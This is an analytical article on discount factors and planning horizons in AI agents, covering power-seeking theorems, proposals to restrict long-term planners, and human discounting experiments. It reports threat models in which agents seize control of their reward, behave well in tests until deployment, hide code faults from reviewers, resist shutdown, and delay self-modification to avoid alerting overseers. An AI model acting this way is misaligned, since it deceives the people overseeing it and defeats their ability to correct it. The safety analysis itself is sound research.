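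In practice, designers would mostly use a γ slightly below 1, where less has been proved. Power changes continuously with γ, so an action that gains strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so at values close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to show that such actions also tend to be optimal there. They only conjecture that optimal policies near γ = 1 accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also give an example in which, even at γ = 1, the route to the state with more power (3/4 instead of 2/3) is optimal under only a third of the reward functions.

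These theorems all concern optimal policies, which trained agents rarely reach. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results to many other decision-making procedures.

### A proposal to restrict long-term planning agents

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues proposed in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. The article defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon, according to the host of a 2024 Center for AI Policy interview with Michael Cohen.

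Their argument starts from the fact that people can withhold an agent's reward. As long as they can, a capable agent that maximises reward over a long future risks losing all of it. The agent therefore has an incentive to take control of whatever supplies the reward and then prevent anyone from interfering. Safety tests may not reveal this incentive, because a test that gives the agent a real chance to escape is itself dangerous, and an agent that recognises a fake chance can behave well until its developers deploy it. Cohen warned in the interview that tricking agents in tests could work for years and then fail with the first agent that sees through the trick.

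Cohen and colleagues also propose mandatory reporting and controls on the resources needed to build long-term planning agents. Cohen accepts that some of these agents would be harmless or even very beneficial, but says that nobody yet knows how to build that kind reliably. He would enforce the ban using lists of dangerous capabilities and estimates of the computing power needed to train such an agent, though he calls the computing threshold crude. Systems that purely imitate people would be exempt.

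A computing threshold measures how capable a system might be, not how far ahead it plans. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. Such sequences don't show the planning horizon either, since an agent could take a thousand actions in a row and choose each one for its immediate reward. Cohen and colleagues' definition uses the horizon that the designers specify, so it might not cover a system trained on short tasks that nevertheless learned to plan far ahead.

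Cohen has also proposed a safer design with a short horizon, which he calls Boxed Myopic AI. The agent works with a person in a sealed room. To leave, the person presses a button that ends the episode, and the door opens only after that. Any effect the agent has on the outside world therefore comes after its last reward. A capable agent might understand those effects, but they couldn't increase its reward. Cohen acknowledges that the seal would make the agent inconvenient for work that needs frequent contact with the economy. The design also assumes that an agent trained this way becomes indifferent to what happens after the episode, which experiments would need to test.

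### Whether short-horizon systems would be enough

A ban on long-term planners would be easier to accept if short-horizon systems could do most of the useful work. In their GPT-3-era essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that they can. They think people would lose control only if AI systems with long-term goals greatly outperformed people assisted by short-term AI. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and doubt that the all-AI firm would have much advantage.

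Barak and Edelman argue mainly that the world becomes harder to predict further ahead. Sophisticated weather models beat simple rules over days, but the advantage disappears over longer periods, and they expect the same in business and politics. They also cite Swedish army test scores, on which chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2 above. This suggests to them that long-term decisions depend less on the skills in which AI excels.

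Their other reason is that it is hard to train an agent on a long task if it receives a reward only at the end. If each step might lead to a dead end, the agent's chance of earning the reward falls exponentially with the length of the task. With a 5% risk per step, it gets through 100 steps about 0.6% of the time. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives. They expect such systems to develop a long-term goal consistently only if it is related to those objectives. They give the example of an AI programmer that writes the tests for its own future code. It could write a faulty test, accepting a low reward now to collect easy rewards later, but it gains nothing from this if its training rewards each task separately.

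Barak and Edelman conclude that developers should put more effort into building equally powerful systems with short horizons, and could use them to monitor and control other AI systems. Their idea of a short-term goal is broad enough to include designing a bridge or writing software to a specification, because someone can judge the finished product on its own merits. Many of the longer tasks that AI systems now complete would still count as short-term, so the rise in METR's task time horizons doesn't refute the essay.

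The Swedish evidence is weak, however. Companies choose chief executives for many qualities besides test scores, and differences among people may be a poor guide to a system far outside the human range. Unpredictability also doesn't necessarily limit the advantage of a long-term planner. An agent that keeps gaining money and technology becomes better prepared for many futures without predicting which one will occur. It might also need only simple steps, such as breaking into one computer after another, and Barak and Edelman agree that AI would excel at these.

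A further objection is that developers may lengthen the horizon themselves while correcting mistakes. Suppose a company scores its AI programmer on user reports from the first hour after each release, and the system learns to hide faults for an hour. A month later, the company discovers some of these faults, labels those releases as failures and adds them to the training data. The system may learn to stop hiding faults, or it may learn to hide them for longer than a month. Although the company wanted a system with a short horizon, each such correction extends the specified horizon by rewarding the system for considering what people will discover later.

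This mechanism is hypothetical, and companies have a reason to prevent it because hidden faults would damage their own business. That incentive is weaker when the faults harm someone else. A company could also avoid the problem by having reviewers judge the code before release, though the reviewers might miss faults that appear only in use.

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

How dangerous a long horizon is depends on the plans it encourages. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the inference that agents that avoid shutdown would also permanently disempower humanity. He accepts that power would help an agent achieve many goals. But an agent with several goals may refuse to pursue one if doing so would set back the others too much. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he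 could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems don't explain why an agent would want to take control. Avoiding shutdown would help an agent that already had that goal, but wouldn't give it the goal. The theorems also define power as being well placed to achieve one's goals, which an agent devoted to helping people would want too.

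Thorstad also questions the method of counting reward functions. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can do nothing but count sheep in different ways. By the logic of the theorems, most reward functions would then favour entering Dreamland and never leaving. Either this is an easy way to make agents safe, or a sophisticated agent would treat all those states as equivalent to shutdown, in which case the number of available states is weak evidence of what it will do. Thorstad finds the second more plausible. He adds that swapping rewards between states is a poor model of how training goes wrong, because a well-trained agent wouldn't easily have ended up with the swapped values.

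These objections apply at any discount factor. If they are right, shortening the horizon improves safety less. But a gap in the argument that long-horizon agents are dangerous doesn't show that they are safe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

The number of reward functions matters even less when the reward is correct and only the discount factor is in doubt. A correct reward function already includes the harm an agent would do to people by gaining power, so the agent's choice depends on when that harm occurs.

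### Harms that arrive late

Shortening an agent's horizon weakens its incentive to pursue slow plans to gain power, but also its incentive to avoid slow damage. A harm of 1,000 that arrives in 100 steps is discounted to 366 at γ = 0.99 and to 0.03 at γ = 0.9. The agent with γ = 0.9 would accept that harm for any immediate benefit above 0.03, even though its reward function includes the harm in full.

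The two effects can combine badly. Suppose the extra computers from the earlier example still cost 20 to buy, but cooling them uses so much water that it causes a shortage, which costs 10 per step from step 200 onwards.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Value of the extra income | Weight of the shortage | Net value after the price of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 3.5 | 0.0 | −16.5 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 40.9 | 8.8 | +12.1 |
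| 0.99 | 100 | 90.4 | 134.0 | −63.5 |

The agent with the longest horizon declines to buy the computers because of the shortage, and the one with the shortest horizon declines because the income arrives too late. The agent with γ = 0.98, an effective horizon of 50 steps, buys them, as would any agent with an effective horizon between about 29 and 71 steps. Designers who reduced the horizon from 100 steps to 50 as a precaution would cause the shortage, and a further reduction would prevent it only if the horizon fell below about 29 steps.

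This pattern depends on the harm coming well after the benefit, as it often does with pollution and wear on equipment. It disappears if someone predicts the harm and subtracts it from the reward at the time of purchase. Designers who choose a short horizon therefore rely more on people to predict delayed harm.

### Short horizons and risk-taking

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) shows mathematically that an agent with a short horizon may also take more risks. The agent has a budget that rises and falls with its rewards. If the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop and earns nothing more. It also can't lose more than it has, so if an agent with a budget of 10 causes a loss of 100, it loses only 10 and somebody else bears the remaining 90.

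They illustrate this with an AI assistant whose budget is a user's patience. The user ends the conversation when it runs out. In each round, the assistant can choose among three actions:

| Action | Possible results | True average reward | Average reward the assistant experiences with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 always | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
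| Extreme, very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant gives the extreme answer, even though the moderate one is better for the user on average. Both possible losses would end the conversation and use up the assistant's whole budget, so it prefers the answer that fails less often, regardless of how bad the failure would be.

When many rounds remain, the assistant also loses the reward from later rounds if the conversation ends early. Asking for more detail never ends the conversation, so at a low budget a far-sighted assistant does this first to build up the user's patience. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that, in general, agents with low budgets tend to seek risk when the horizon is short and avoid it when the horizon is long. With a large enough budget, they choose the action with the highest average reward.

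In the policies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues calculated, the agent stops choosing the risky action somewhere between horizons of 100 and 200 rounds. A rough calculation for the assistant may explain why the switch comes so late. A successful extreme answer raises the budget from 10 to 20 in one round, while asking for detail takes ten rounds to do the same. Saving nine rounds, worth about 7 each, gains about 63. But the extreme answer also carries a 5% chance of losing all future reward. The expected loss exceeds 63 only when future reward totals more than 1,260, which takes about 180 rounds to accumulate.

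The model uses a fixed number of rounds and no discounting, but a low γ has a similar effect. At γ = 0.9, the assistant's entire future is worth about 70, however many rounds remain. A 5% chance of losing it reduces expected value by about 3.5, while the extreme answer gains 8 more than asking for detail, so the assistant takes the risk every time its budget is 10.

A larger penalty for the worst result doesn't help, because the assistant's own loss never exceeds its budget. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest raising the reward for the neutral result instead, so that asking for detail becomes more attractive. This works only if some available action can't lead to the bad result. They also suggest lengthening the horizon, and they derive a rough estimate of how many extra steps are needed before a safer action becomes optimal.

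This remedy conflicts with the case for short horizons. The far-sighted assistant is careful because it wants to keep operating, which is also why Turner and colleagues' agents avoid shutdown. In the conversation, the assistant keeps operating by not upsetting the user, but an agent that could disable its off switch might do that instead. The model leaves out this possibility and assumes a single resource and an agent that knows all the probabilities, so it doesn't settle which danger is greater in practice.

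### Paying an agent later for cooperation

Developers might offer an AI system a later reward for cooperating now, such as by admitting that its goals differ from theirs. The shorter the system's horizon, the larger this reward must be. Suppose the system could gain 10 immediately by refusing, and the developers can deliver the reward only after 100 steps. With a discount factor of γ per step, the reward has to exceed 10/γ¹⁰⁰, which is about 27 at γ = 0.99 and about 376,000 at γ = 0.9. If the system gives no weight to anything after its episode ends, no reward after that point is large enough. The developers would also have to offer more if the system doubted their promise.

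The delay matters less if the benefit of refusing is also far away. If the gain of 10 arrived at step 90 and the payment at step 100, the developers would need to pay about 11 at γ = 0.99 and 29 at γ = 0.9. Some impatient systems need no payment to give up a slow plan. The agent with γ = 0.9, for example, already declines to buy the extra computers. Late payment works worst when an impatient system can gain something at once, for example by hiding a fault just before a review. Developers could pay part of the reward immediately, but they would not yet have had time to check whether the system had cooperated.

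## Mathematical results on discount rates that change over time

An agent with a constant discount factor keeps to its plans, even if the factor is too high or too low. At γ = 0.9, the server agent prefers the quick fix whether the fault is happening now or is still 50 steps away. If the discount rate depends on how far off a reward is, the agent may plan to make the lasting repair but then apply the quick fix when the fault occurs.

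### Three discounting formulas

| Rule | Weight of a reward at delay D | Effect of one more step of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γᴰ | Removes the same share of the weight at every delay |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1+kD) | Removes a large share at first and a smaller one later |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 at D = 0, then βδᴰ | Removes an extra share at the first step, then a constant one |

Here k is a positive number that sets the steepness, and β and δ lie between 0 and 1. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), the economist Laibson introduced the quasi-hyperbolic rule because it approximates the hyperbola but is easier to analyse. Researchers use both rules mainly to describe people's choices, though some have also fitted the hyperbola to language models' choices.

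Suppose an agent with k = 0.1 per day can have 50 today or 100 in 20 days. The larger sum is worth 100/(1+2) = 33, so the agent takes the 50. If both sums are 60 days further away, the smaller is worth 50/(1+6) = 7.1 and the larger 100/(1+8) = 11.1, so the agent plans to wait for the 100. But on day 60 it faces the original choice again and takes the 50. Economists call this a preference reversal. It happens when the smaller sum is ten days away, although the agent has learned nothing new.

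A quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99 also takes the 50 today, because the 100 is worth only 41. It switches to the 50 only on the day the 50 becomes available, because β halves both values until then. An exponential agent never reverses its preference, because an extra 60 days multiplies both of its values by γ⁶⁰ and leaves their order unchanged.

With k = 0.2 per step, the server agent plans the lasting repair for any fault at least three steps away, but applies the quick fix once the fault is two or fewer steps away. An engineer who read its maintenance plan would approve it and still get the wrong behaviour.

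### Which rules keep plans consistent

The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, distinguished two reasons for giving a future pleasure more or less weight. The weight he gives to champagne next September 26 might depend on how far away the date is, or on the fact that it is his birthday. Only the weight based on distance changes as the date approaches.

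Strotz showed that among discounting rules that depend only on delay, only exponential discounting is time-consistent. An agent is time-consistent, meaning it keeps to its plan, if the relative weight of any two future dates stays the same as they approach. When weights depend only on delay, this requires the ratio between the weights at delays D+1 and D to be the same for every D. If that ratio is γ, the weight at delay D is γᴰ.

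Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, also allowed the rule to change with the agent's age. They write d(k,t) for the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward at time t. The agent is consistent in every environment exactly when, for each age k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

d(k,t) = αₖ × d(1,t) for every t from k onwards

The agent can rescale its original weights but must keep their proportions. Rescaling affects every plan equally, so it can't change which is best. If the ratio between two dates' weights changes, some pair of rewards on those dates will make the agent prefer one at first and the other later. The original weights can follow any pattern, as long as each stays attached to its date.

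A fixed lifetime satisfies this condition. The server agent that trains in 20-step episodes makes lasting repairs early in the episode and quick fixes near the end, but it doesn't abandon a plan, because at step 1 it already intends to use the quick fix for a fault at step 17. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) gives its agents a fixed lifetime for this reason.

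A sliding window, which always covers the next H steps, violates the condition because new dates keep entering the window. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent with H = 2 that can collect a single reward, which grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on while the agent waits. At step 1 the agent can collect 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it waits. At step 2 it waits again, because 3/4 is more than 2/3. The same comparison recurs at every step, so it never collects the reward. An agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 waits two steps and takes 3/4.

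Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead use such a window. Lattimore and Hutter think these programs rarely fail this way because most strategic games don't have this reward structure. A software agent that can always improve its work slightly before submitting it is closer to their example.

A long enough window does little harm if the agent also discounts exponentially inside it. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's loss, judged by its original weights, is at most a sum of the differences between the weights it uses at different ages. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the largest possible return is about 10. Their bound on the loss is then about 0.1 with a window of 50 steps, but about 4.5 with a window of 10 steps, which is too large to guarantee much.

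Asking an agent about near and distant choices on a single day doesn't establish that it is inconsistent over time. Suppose an agent always weights a reward on day t by 1/(1 + 0.1t), counting from day 0. On day 0 it prefers 50 now to 100 on day 20, and 100 on day 80 to 50 on day 60, just as the hyperbolic agent does. But on day 60 it still uses the day-0 weights, so it waits for the 100 as planned.

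*Time consistency and stationarity* explains the missing assumption, called invariance. An agent satisfies invariance if, whenever it prefers one delayed reward to another today, it has the same preference later when the delays are the same. People don't always satisfy it. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) found that about half of the subjects who made inconsistent choices had preferences that didn't reverse when both rewards were delayed further. Testing an AI system for inconsistency therefore requires giving it the choice again later.

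### Agents that foresee their own inconsistency

An agent that knows its preferences will change can treat its future selves as other players in a game. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the agent can take a reward of 4 at step 1, which ends the task, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 at step 2 and stop, or take 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3. At step 1, it weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it weights rewards at the two remaining steps by 3 and 1.

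| Rewards by step | Value at step 1 | Value of what remains at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, then nothing | 8 | – |
| 1, 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

An agent that expects to keep to its plan continues, expecting a value of 9, but changes its plan at step 2 and ends up with 5. An agent that foresees this change takes the 4 immediately, for a value of 8.

This kind of reasoning leads to an equilibrium, a policy that no self would want to depart from if the others follow it. Lattimore and Hutter prove that one exists under mild conditions, but there may be several. For example, one equilibrium for the agent with the two-step window is to collect its reward only at even-numbered steps. At step 1 it waits for the 2/3. At step 2 it knows that it won't collect at step 3, so it takes the 2/3. Collecting only at odd-numbered steps is also an equilibrium. It gives the agent 1/2 at step 1, and both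 policies are better than waiting forever.

Even with foresight, the agent doesn't behave like one that discounts exponentially. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* cites economic models in which foresighted quasi-hyperbolic consumers save too little, and another model that has a continuum of equilibria. When there are many equilibria, someone who knew the agent's discount rule exactly might still be unable to predict its behaviour. Learning an equilibrium is a different problem from ordinary reinforcement learning, and *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress on it in continuous time as very limited.

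The agent may do better if it can restrict its later choices. Strotz calls this precommitment, and opens his article with Odysseus asking his crew to tie him up. In the choice between 50 on day 60 and 100 on day 80, the hyperbolic agent would sacrifice up to 11.1 − 7.1 = 4 in reward today to remove the smaller option. On day 60 it would sacrifice up to 50 − 33.3 = 16.7 to get the option back, so the commitment works only if undoing it requires at least that much. The server agent could give up its permission to apply quick fixes, but it would have a reason to recover that permission when a fault occurred.

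*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) models several such devices. A deadline removes the option of doing a task later, and the paper finds that removing options this way is powerful. With another device, the agent pays in advance to place extra rewards along its path, but in some tasks its total reward still falls exponentially short of the best possible. Strotz adds that uncertainty makes commitment less attractive, because people also value keeping their options open.

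### Simulations of procrastination and growing horizons

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) simulated agents that knew their environment perfectly in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*. At each step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000, which required six consecutive steps. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward earned 792 and always pursuing the large one earned 33,000.

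Exponential agents took the small reward at γ = 0.4 or below and pursued the large one at 0.6 or above, and they never departed from the plan they had made one step earlier. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1.8 departed from its previous plan at all 200 steps. It always planned to take the small reward once more and then pursue the large one, so it never pursued the large one and earned 792. Hyperbolic agents kept to their plans at the other ten values of k tested, from 1.0 to 3.0.

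A third agent used power discounting, which gives a reward at time t the weight t^(−1.01). Time runs from the start of the agent's life, so the rule is consistent, but the agent's horizon grows as it ages. The weight halves each time the agent's age roughly doubles, so the half-life is about 10 steps at age 10 and 1,000 steps at age 1,000. The simulated agent took only small rewards for about 100 steps, then began to alternate between small and large ones, and eventually pursued only the large ones. Early tests of such an agent would understate how far ahead it will later plan.

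The values at which these changes happened are unreliable, though. Lamont and colleagues report that larger values of k made the agent more patient, the opposite of what their formula implies. By that formula, at k = 1.8 starting at once is worth about 1000/10 = 100 and starting one step later about 4 + 1000/11.8 = 89, so an exact planner would start at once, and would procrastinate only above k ≈ 8. An exact power-discounting planner would also pursue the large reward from the start. The agents planned by random sampling, which may explain part of the mismatch. Procrastination and growing horizons follow from the mathematics, but the simulations don't show when to expect them.

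*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) compared two hyperbolic agents on 50 Atari games. One measured delay from the current step, which makes it inconsistent over time, and the other measured delay from the beginning of the game. The consistent agent did better in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18%, and still did considerably better when the inconsistent agent was also given the time. Part of the gain may come from a longer horizon, because the consistent agent discounts less steeply as the game goes on.

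### Whether a rational AI would discount exponentially

*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) argues that a rational artificial general intelligence (AGI) need not discount exponentially. Economists call an agent rational if it can rank all its options without contradiction and chooses the one it ranks highest. On Monday, an agent that discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per day prefers 30 on Wednesday (discounted value 10) to 16 on Tuesday (discounted value 8). On Tuesday, it prefers the 16, which is now worth 16, to the 30, which is now worth 15. It is rational by this definition on both days. Paul Samuelson, who proposed the exponential formula in 1937, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary.

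The argument is correct for that definition, which covers only preferences at a single time. Ruling out preference reversals requires a further assumption, such as Pitis's axiom that a plan made before an action must agree with the preference after it. Philosophers disagree about such assumptions. In *Rationality and Time Bias*, Podgorski (2025) finds it surprisingly hard to justify the common view that only some ways of caring about time are rational.

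Miller and Yampolskiy also claim that if an AGI's preferences emerged unpredictably from its code, they would almost certainly be inconsistent, because most discount functions are. This is less convincing, since the number of possible functions doesn't show which ones training produces. Engineers commonly train with a constant discount factor γ or a fixed episode, and both are consistent, although a trained system may not learn the rule they specified. The paper also says an AGI might become inconsistent by adopting human preferences, which seems more plausible for systems that learn from human writing.

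An inconsistent AGI might try to control its future self. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it could make following the old plan the future self's safest choice by reducing that self's intelligence and resources, or by corrupting the information that self receives. They acknowledge that this could lead to bad decisions and wouldn't work if the future self faced too many unforeseen situations.

The opposing argument is that such an agent would rewrite its own discounting, because by its current preferences every later reversal is a loss, and one change would prevent them all. Miller and Yampolskiy give the formula for this change, which weights a reward t periods away by 1/(1+t+m), where m is the number of periods since the agent made the change. They don't think an AGI is certain to make it, because its creators may have blocked such changes, it may dislike making them, or it may delay them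 to avoid alerting people who could still stop it.

However, an agent can become consistent without becoming exponential. In *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, abramdemski (2012) points out that a hyperbolic agent able to modify itself perfectly would fix its curve to one point in time, and its discounting would then flatten over the rest of its life. With k = 0.1 per day, delaying an immediate reward by 10 days halves its weight when the agent makes the change. A thousand days later, halving the weight takes a delay of 1,010 days. Designers who chose a steep hyperbola to keep an agent short-sighted could therefore end up with one that plans years ahead. An exponential agent has no inconsistency to remove, so it lacks this reason to change its horizon.

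### Why no constant discount factor describes the failure

The choices between 50 and 100 already rule out every constant γ. Taking 50 now over 100 in 20 days implies a γ below 0.966 per day, while preferring 100 on day 80 to 50 on day 60 implies a γ above it. An observer who nevertheless fits a constant γ to the hyperbolic agent gets a different answer for each delay:

| Delay (days) | Weight at k = 0.1 | Constant γ that gives the same weight | Effective horizon at that γ (days) |
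|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 11 |
| 20 | 0.333 | 0.947 | 19 |
| 80 | 0.111 | 0.973 | 37 |
| 365 | 0.027 | 0.990 | 101 |

Raising the larger reward from 100 to 160 makes the agent wait 20 days for it, but not 40. The agent still plans a 40-day wait in advance and then abandons it. The advantage reward from Knox and colleagues' proof does produce the right behaviour in a fixed environment, because the agent never gains by postponing the best action, whatever weights it uses. This reward corrects the agent's actions by removing every trade-off over time, but the agent's discount rule remains inconsistent.

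If an agent foresees its own reversals, its choices may not maximise any weighted sum of rewards, even with a separate weight for every date. Lattimore and Hutter show this by reducing the reward at step 2 of their three-step example from 3 to 1. The agent will no longer want to stop at step 2, so at step 1 it now continues, for a value of 9, instead of taking the 4. An agent that simply maximises a weighted sum of rewards would not start continuing because a later reward was reduced, since the reduction can never make continuing more valuable.

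## Experiments on human discounting and what an AI can infer from them

Designers who haven't specified a horizon might try to estimate one from people. They could ask people to choose between earlier and later rewards and calculate a discount factor from the answers, or have an AI system infer what people want from their behaviour. Economists and psychologists have run such choice experiments since the 1980s, and their estimates vary enormously. Inference from behaviour is mathematically ambiguous because many combinations of reward and discounting lead to the same actions.

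### Choices between smaller and larger sums of money

Most experiments offer people a smaller sum soon or a larger sum later. The researcher changes the amounts or the delay until a person finds both options equally good, then calculates the discount rate that makes them equal. In 1999 the psychologists Kris Kirby, Nancy Petry and Warren Bickel published a widely used questionnaire with 27 of these choices. One is between $54 today and $55 in 117 days, and only a very patient person would wait. Another is between $11 today and $30 in a week, and all but very impatient people would wait. Under the hyperbolic formula, finding the two options equally good implies a k of 0.00016 per day for the first choice and 0.25 for the second, so the questionnaire covers a more than thousandfold range of discount rates.

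*Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) reviews the research up to that point. It describes a 1981 experiment in which the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want after a delay instead of $15 now. The table gives the median answers and the yearly discount rates they imply under continuous compounding.

| Delay | Amount as good as $15 now | Discount rate per year | Half-life at that rate |
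|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $20 | 345% | 2.4 months |
| 1 year | $50 | 120% | 7 months |
| 10 years | $100 | 19% | 3.7 years |

The discount rate falls as the delay grows, a pattern known as declining impatience. Between the first year and the tenth, people's answers imply a rate of only 7.7% a year. A hyperbola fits such data better than a constant discount factor. Experimenters have observed preference reversals in both pigeons and people.

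It is less clear how far the decline continues. When Frederick and colleagues compared average estimates across studies, discount rates were lower in studies with longer delays. But when they excluded studies with average delays of a year or less, the correlation between delay and discount factor was almost exactly zero.

Daniel Read offered a different explanation in 2001. He measured discounting over two years and over each of the three eight-month periods within them. The discount rate was about the same in all three periods, so impatience did not decline. But people discounted the three periods more in total than they discounted the two years as a whole. For example, if each eight-month delay takes away 20% of a reward's value, three in a row should take away 49%, but people discount the full two years by less than that. If Read is right, an AI system that learned from people's judgements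 of each short step in a project would be more impatient than the same people are about the whole project.

The discount rate also depends on the amount. Thaler's subjects were on average indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year, between $250 and $350, and between $3,000 and $4,000. These answers imply rates of 139%, 34% and 29%, or yearly discount factors of 0.25, 0.71 and 0.75. Most studies that vary the amount find this magnitude effect. Reinforcement learning normally applies one γ to rewards of every size, so an agent that matched people's patience about small sums would be far too impatient about large ones.

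Other results depend on how the researcher describes the choice. People discount gains more than losses, and many would rather pay a fine at once than later. In one study, people who expected a video recorder in a year would pay an average of $54 to have it immediately, while people who expected it immediately wanted $126 to wait a year. Most people even prefer a job whose wages rise over one whose wages fall when the total is the same, so they choose to receive more of the money later. When Frederick asked 228 people about extra good days at work, they valued 20 this year the same as 21 next year or 40 in five years. Their implied annual discount rate rose from 5% over one year to 15% over five.

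Frederick and colleagues found no sign that estimates of the discount rate were converging on an average. They attribute this to differences in method and to the assumption that one discount rate can sum up all the reasons people care about timing. Those reasons include uncertainty about whether a reward will arrive, the expectation that tastes will change, and a plain preference for having good things sooner.

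### Whether money choices reveal time preference

*Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019; final version 2020) is a review that questions the use of choices between earlier and later money to measure patience. Of the 222 papers it found that measure time preferences, more than 60% used this method. Researchers who use it usually assume that people benefit from money on the day they receive it, but people can save and borrow. Suppose someone can borrow at 5% a year and has a choice between $100 today and $110 in a year. Even a very impatient person should take the $110, borrow $100 to spend today and repay $105 in a year. The choice then depends on the interest rate and gives no information about the person's patience.

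The choice would reveal patience if the person couldn't borrow, or spent every payment on the day it arrived. Some researchers defend the method by assuming that people value income itself, or treat a payment from an experiment as separate from the rest of their finances. The answers give this defence some support, because rates above 100% a year are far higher than most people pay to borrow. People evidently don't compare the offer with a bank loan, but their answers may still not measure how they weigh future wellbeing.

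The measures also predict real decisions poorly. Cohen and colleagues report that the measures almost always explain less than 5% of the variation between people in decisions that involve a trade-off over time. They attribute this to the many other factors that affect such decisions, so they expect better measurements to improve the predictions only somewhat.

People may not use a discount function at all. In 2015 Ericson and other researchers tested a model in which people compare the amounts and delays of the two rewards, in absolute and percentage terms. It predicted choices better than the common discounting models did. Wulff and van den Bos objected in 2017 that pooling the choices of many people gives such models a misleading advantage. If these comparisons are still closer to how people choose, a discount factor calculated from their answers to one set of questions may not carry over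 to another.

### Experiments with food, films and work

Some researchers avoid the problem with money by offering things people consume as soon as they get them. In a study by Read and van Leeuwen, people chose a snack to eat a week later, and 51% of their choices were unhealthy. A week later, the researchers unexpectedly let them choose again, and 83% of their choices were unhealthy. This is better evidence of time inconsistency than most money experiments provide, because the same people faced the same choice twice.

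McClure and colleagues gave thirsty people a choice between squirts of juice five minutes apart. About 40% took the earlier squirt when it was available immediately, 30% when it was ten minutes away and 20% when it was twenty. Under exponential discounting, the share would be the same each time because the gap is always five minutes. In a similar experiment with films, people tended to pick lowbrow films to watch that day and highbrow films for a later week. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger also found inconsistency when people planned unpleasant work for future weeks and then revised the plan once the work was due.

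These experiments have their own weaknesses. A person who gets ice cream in the laboratory may skip a snack afterwards, which cancels part of the reward. In the marshmallow experiment, young children could have one treat now or a better one when the experimenter came back, but nobody told them how long that would take. A child who gave up after a few minutes may have been impatient or concluded that the experimenter wasn't coming soon.

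People also discount different goods at different rates. In one study, people discounted chocolate much more steeply than money, and their discount rate for one explained only 12% of the variation in their rate for the other. A designer who wanted to copy human discounting would first have to decide which good the AI system's task most resembles.

### Whose discounting to copy

Even perfect measurements of how people discount wouldn't settle whether designers should make an AI copy the discounting people show in their choices. Frederick and colleagues point out that people generally don't regard the patterns in these experiments as errors, and that the patterns don't necessarily violate any principle people think they should follow. An assistant that corrected these patterns would be imposing its designers' idea of prudence on its users.

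The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a deeper reason for respecting impatience. He argued that because fewer of our present hopes, plans and loves will survive into the further future, it "cannot be irrational to care less" about that future. In 2002, Frederick found no relation between people's discount rates and how stable they thought their identity was. This suggests that measured discount rates have other causes, though it doesn't refute Parfit's claim about what is rational.

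Some causes of human discounting have nothing to do with the task an AI system would perform. The economist John Rae observed in 1834 that sailors and soldiers spend freely because they may not live long. A server technician whose contract ends next month may prefer a quick fix because somebody else will deal with the fault if it comes back. An AI agent that learned its discounting from that technician would neglect lasting repairs, even though it would still be running the server when the fault returned.

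Designers could instead copy the discounting that people endorse on reflection. The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1738 that when an action was a year away, he always resolved to prefer the greater good. As it came nearer, "a new inclination to the present good" made it hard to keep this resolution, and he would gladly accept any restraint that helped. Many people today accept such restraints, including arrangements whose only purpose is to limit their later choices. On this view, an assistant that orders the snacks should follow the choice made a week ahead.

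It is hard to decide which choice counts as the reflective one. The person who planned to eat fruit didn't have to give up a chocolate bar at that moment, and the hungry person a week later has information the planner lacked. Some economists also explain why people want restraints without assuming that their preferences change. In these models, resisting temptation is itself unpleasant, so a consistent person may want the chocolate bar out of reach. And since people stand by many of their unusual choices, such as preferring wages that rise, reflection might not lead them to a constant discount factor.

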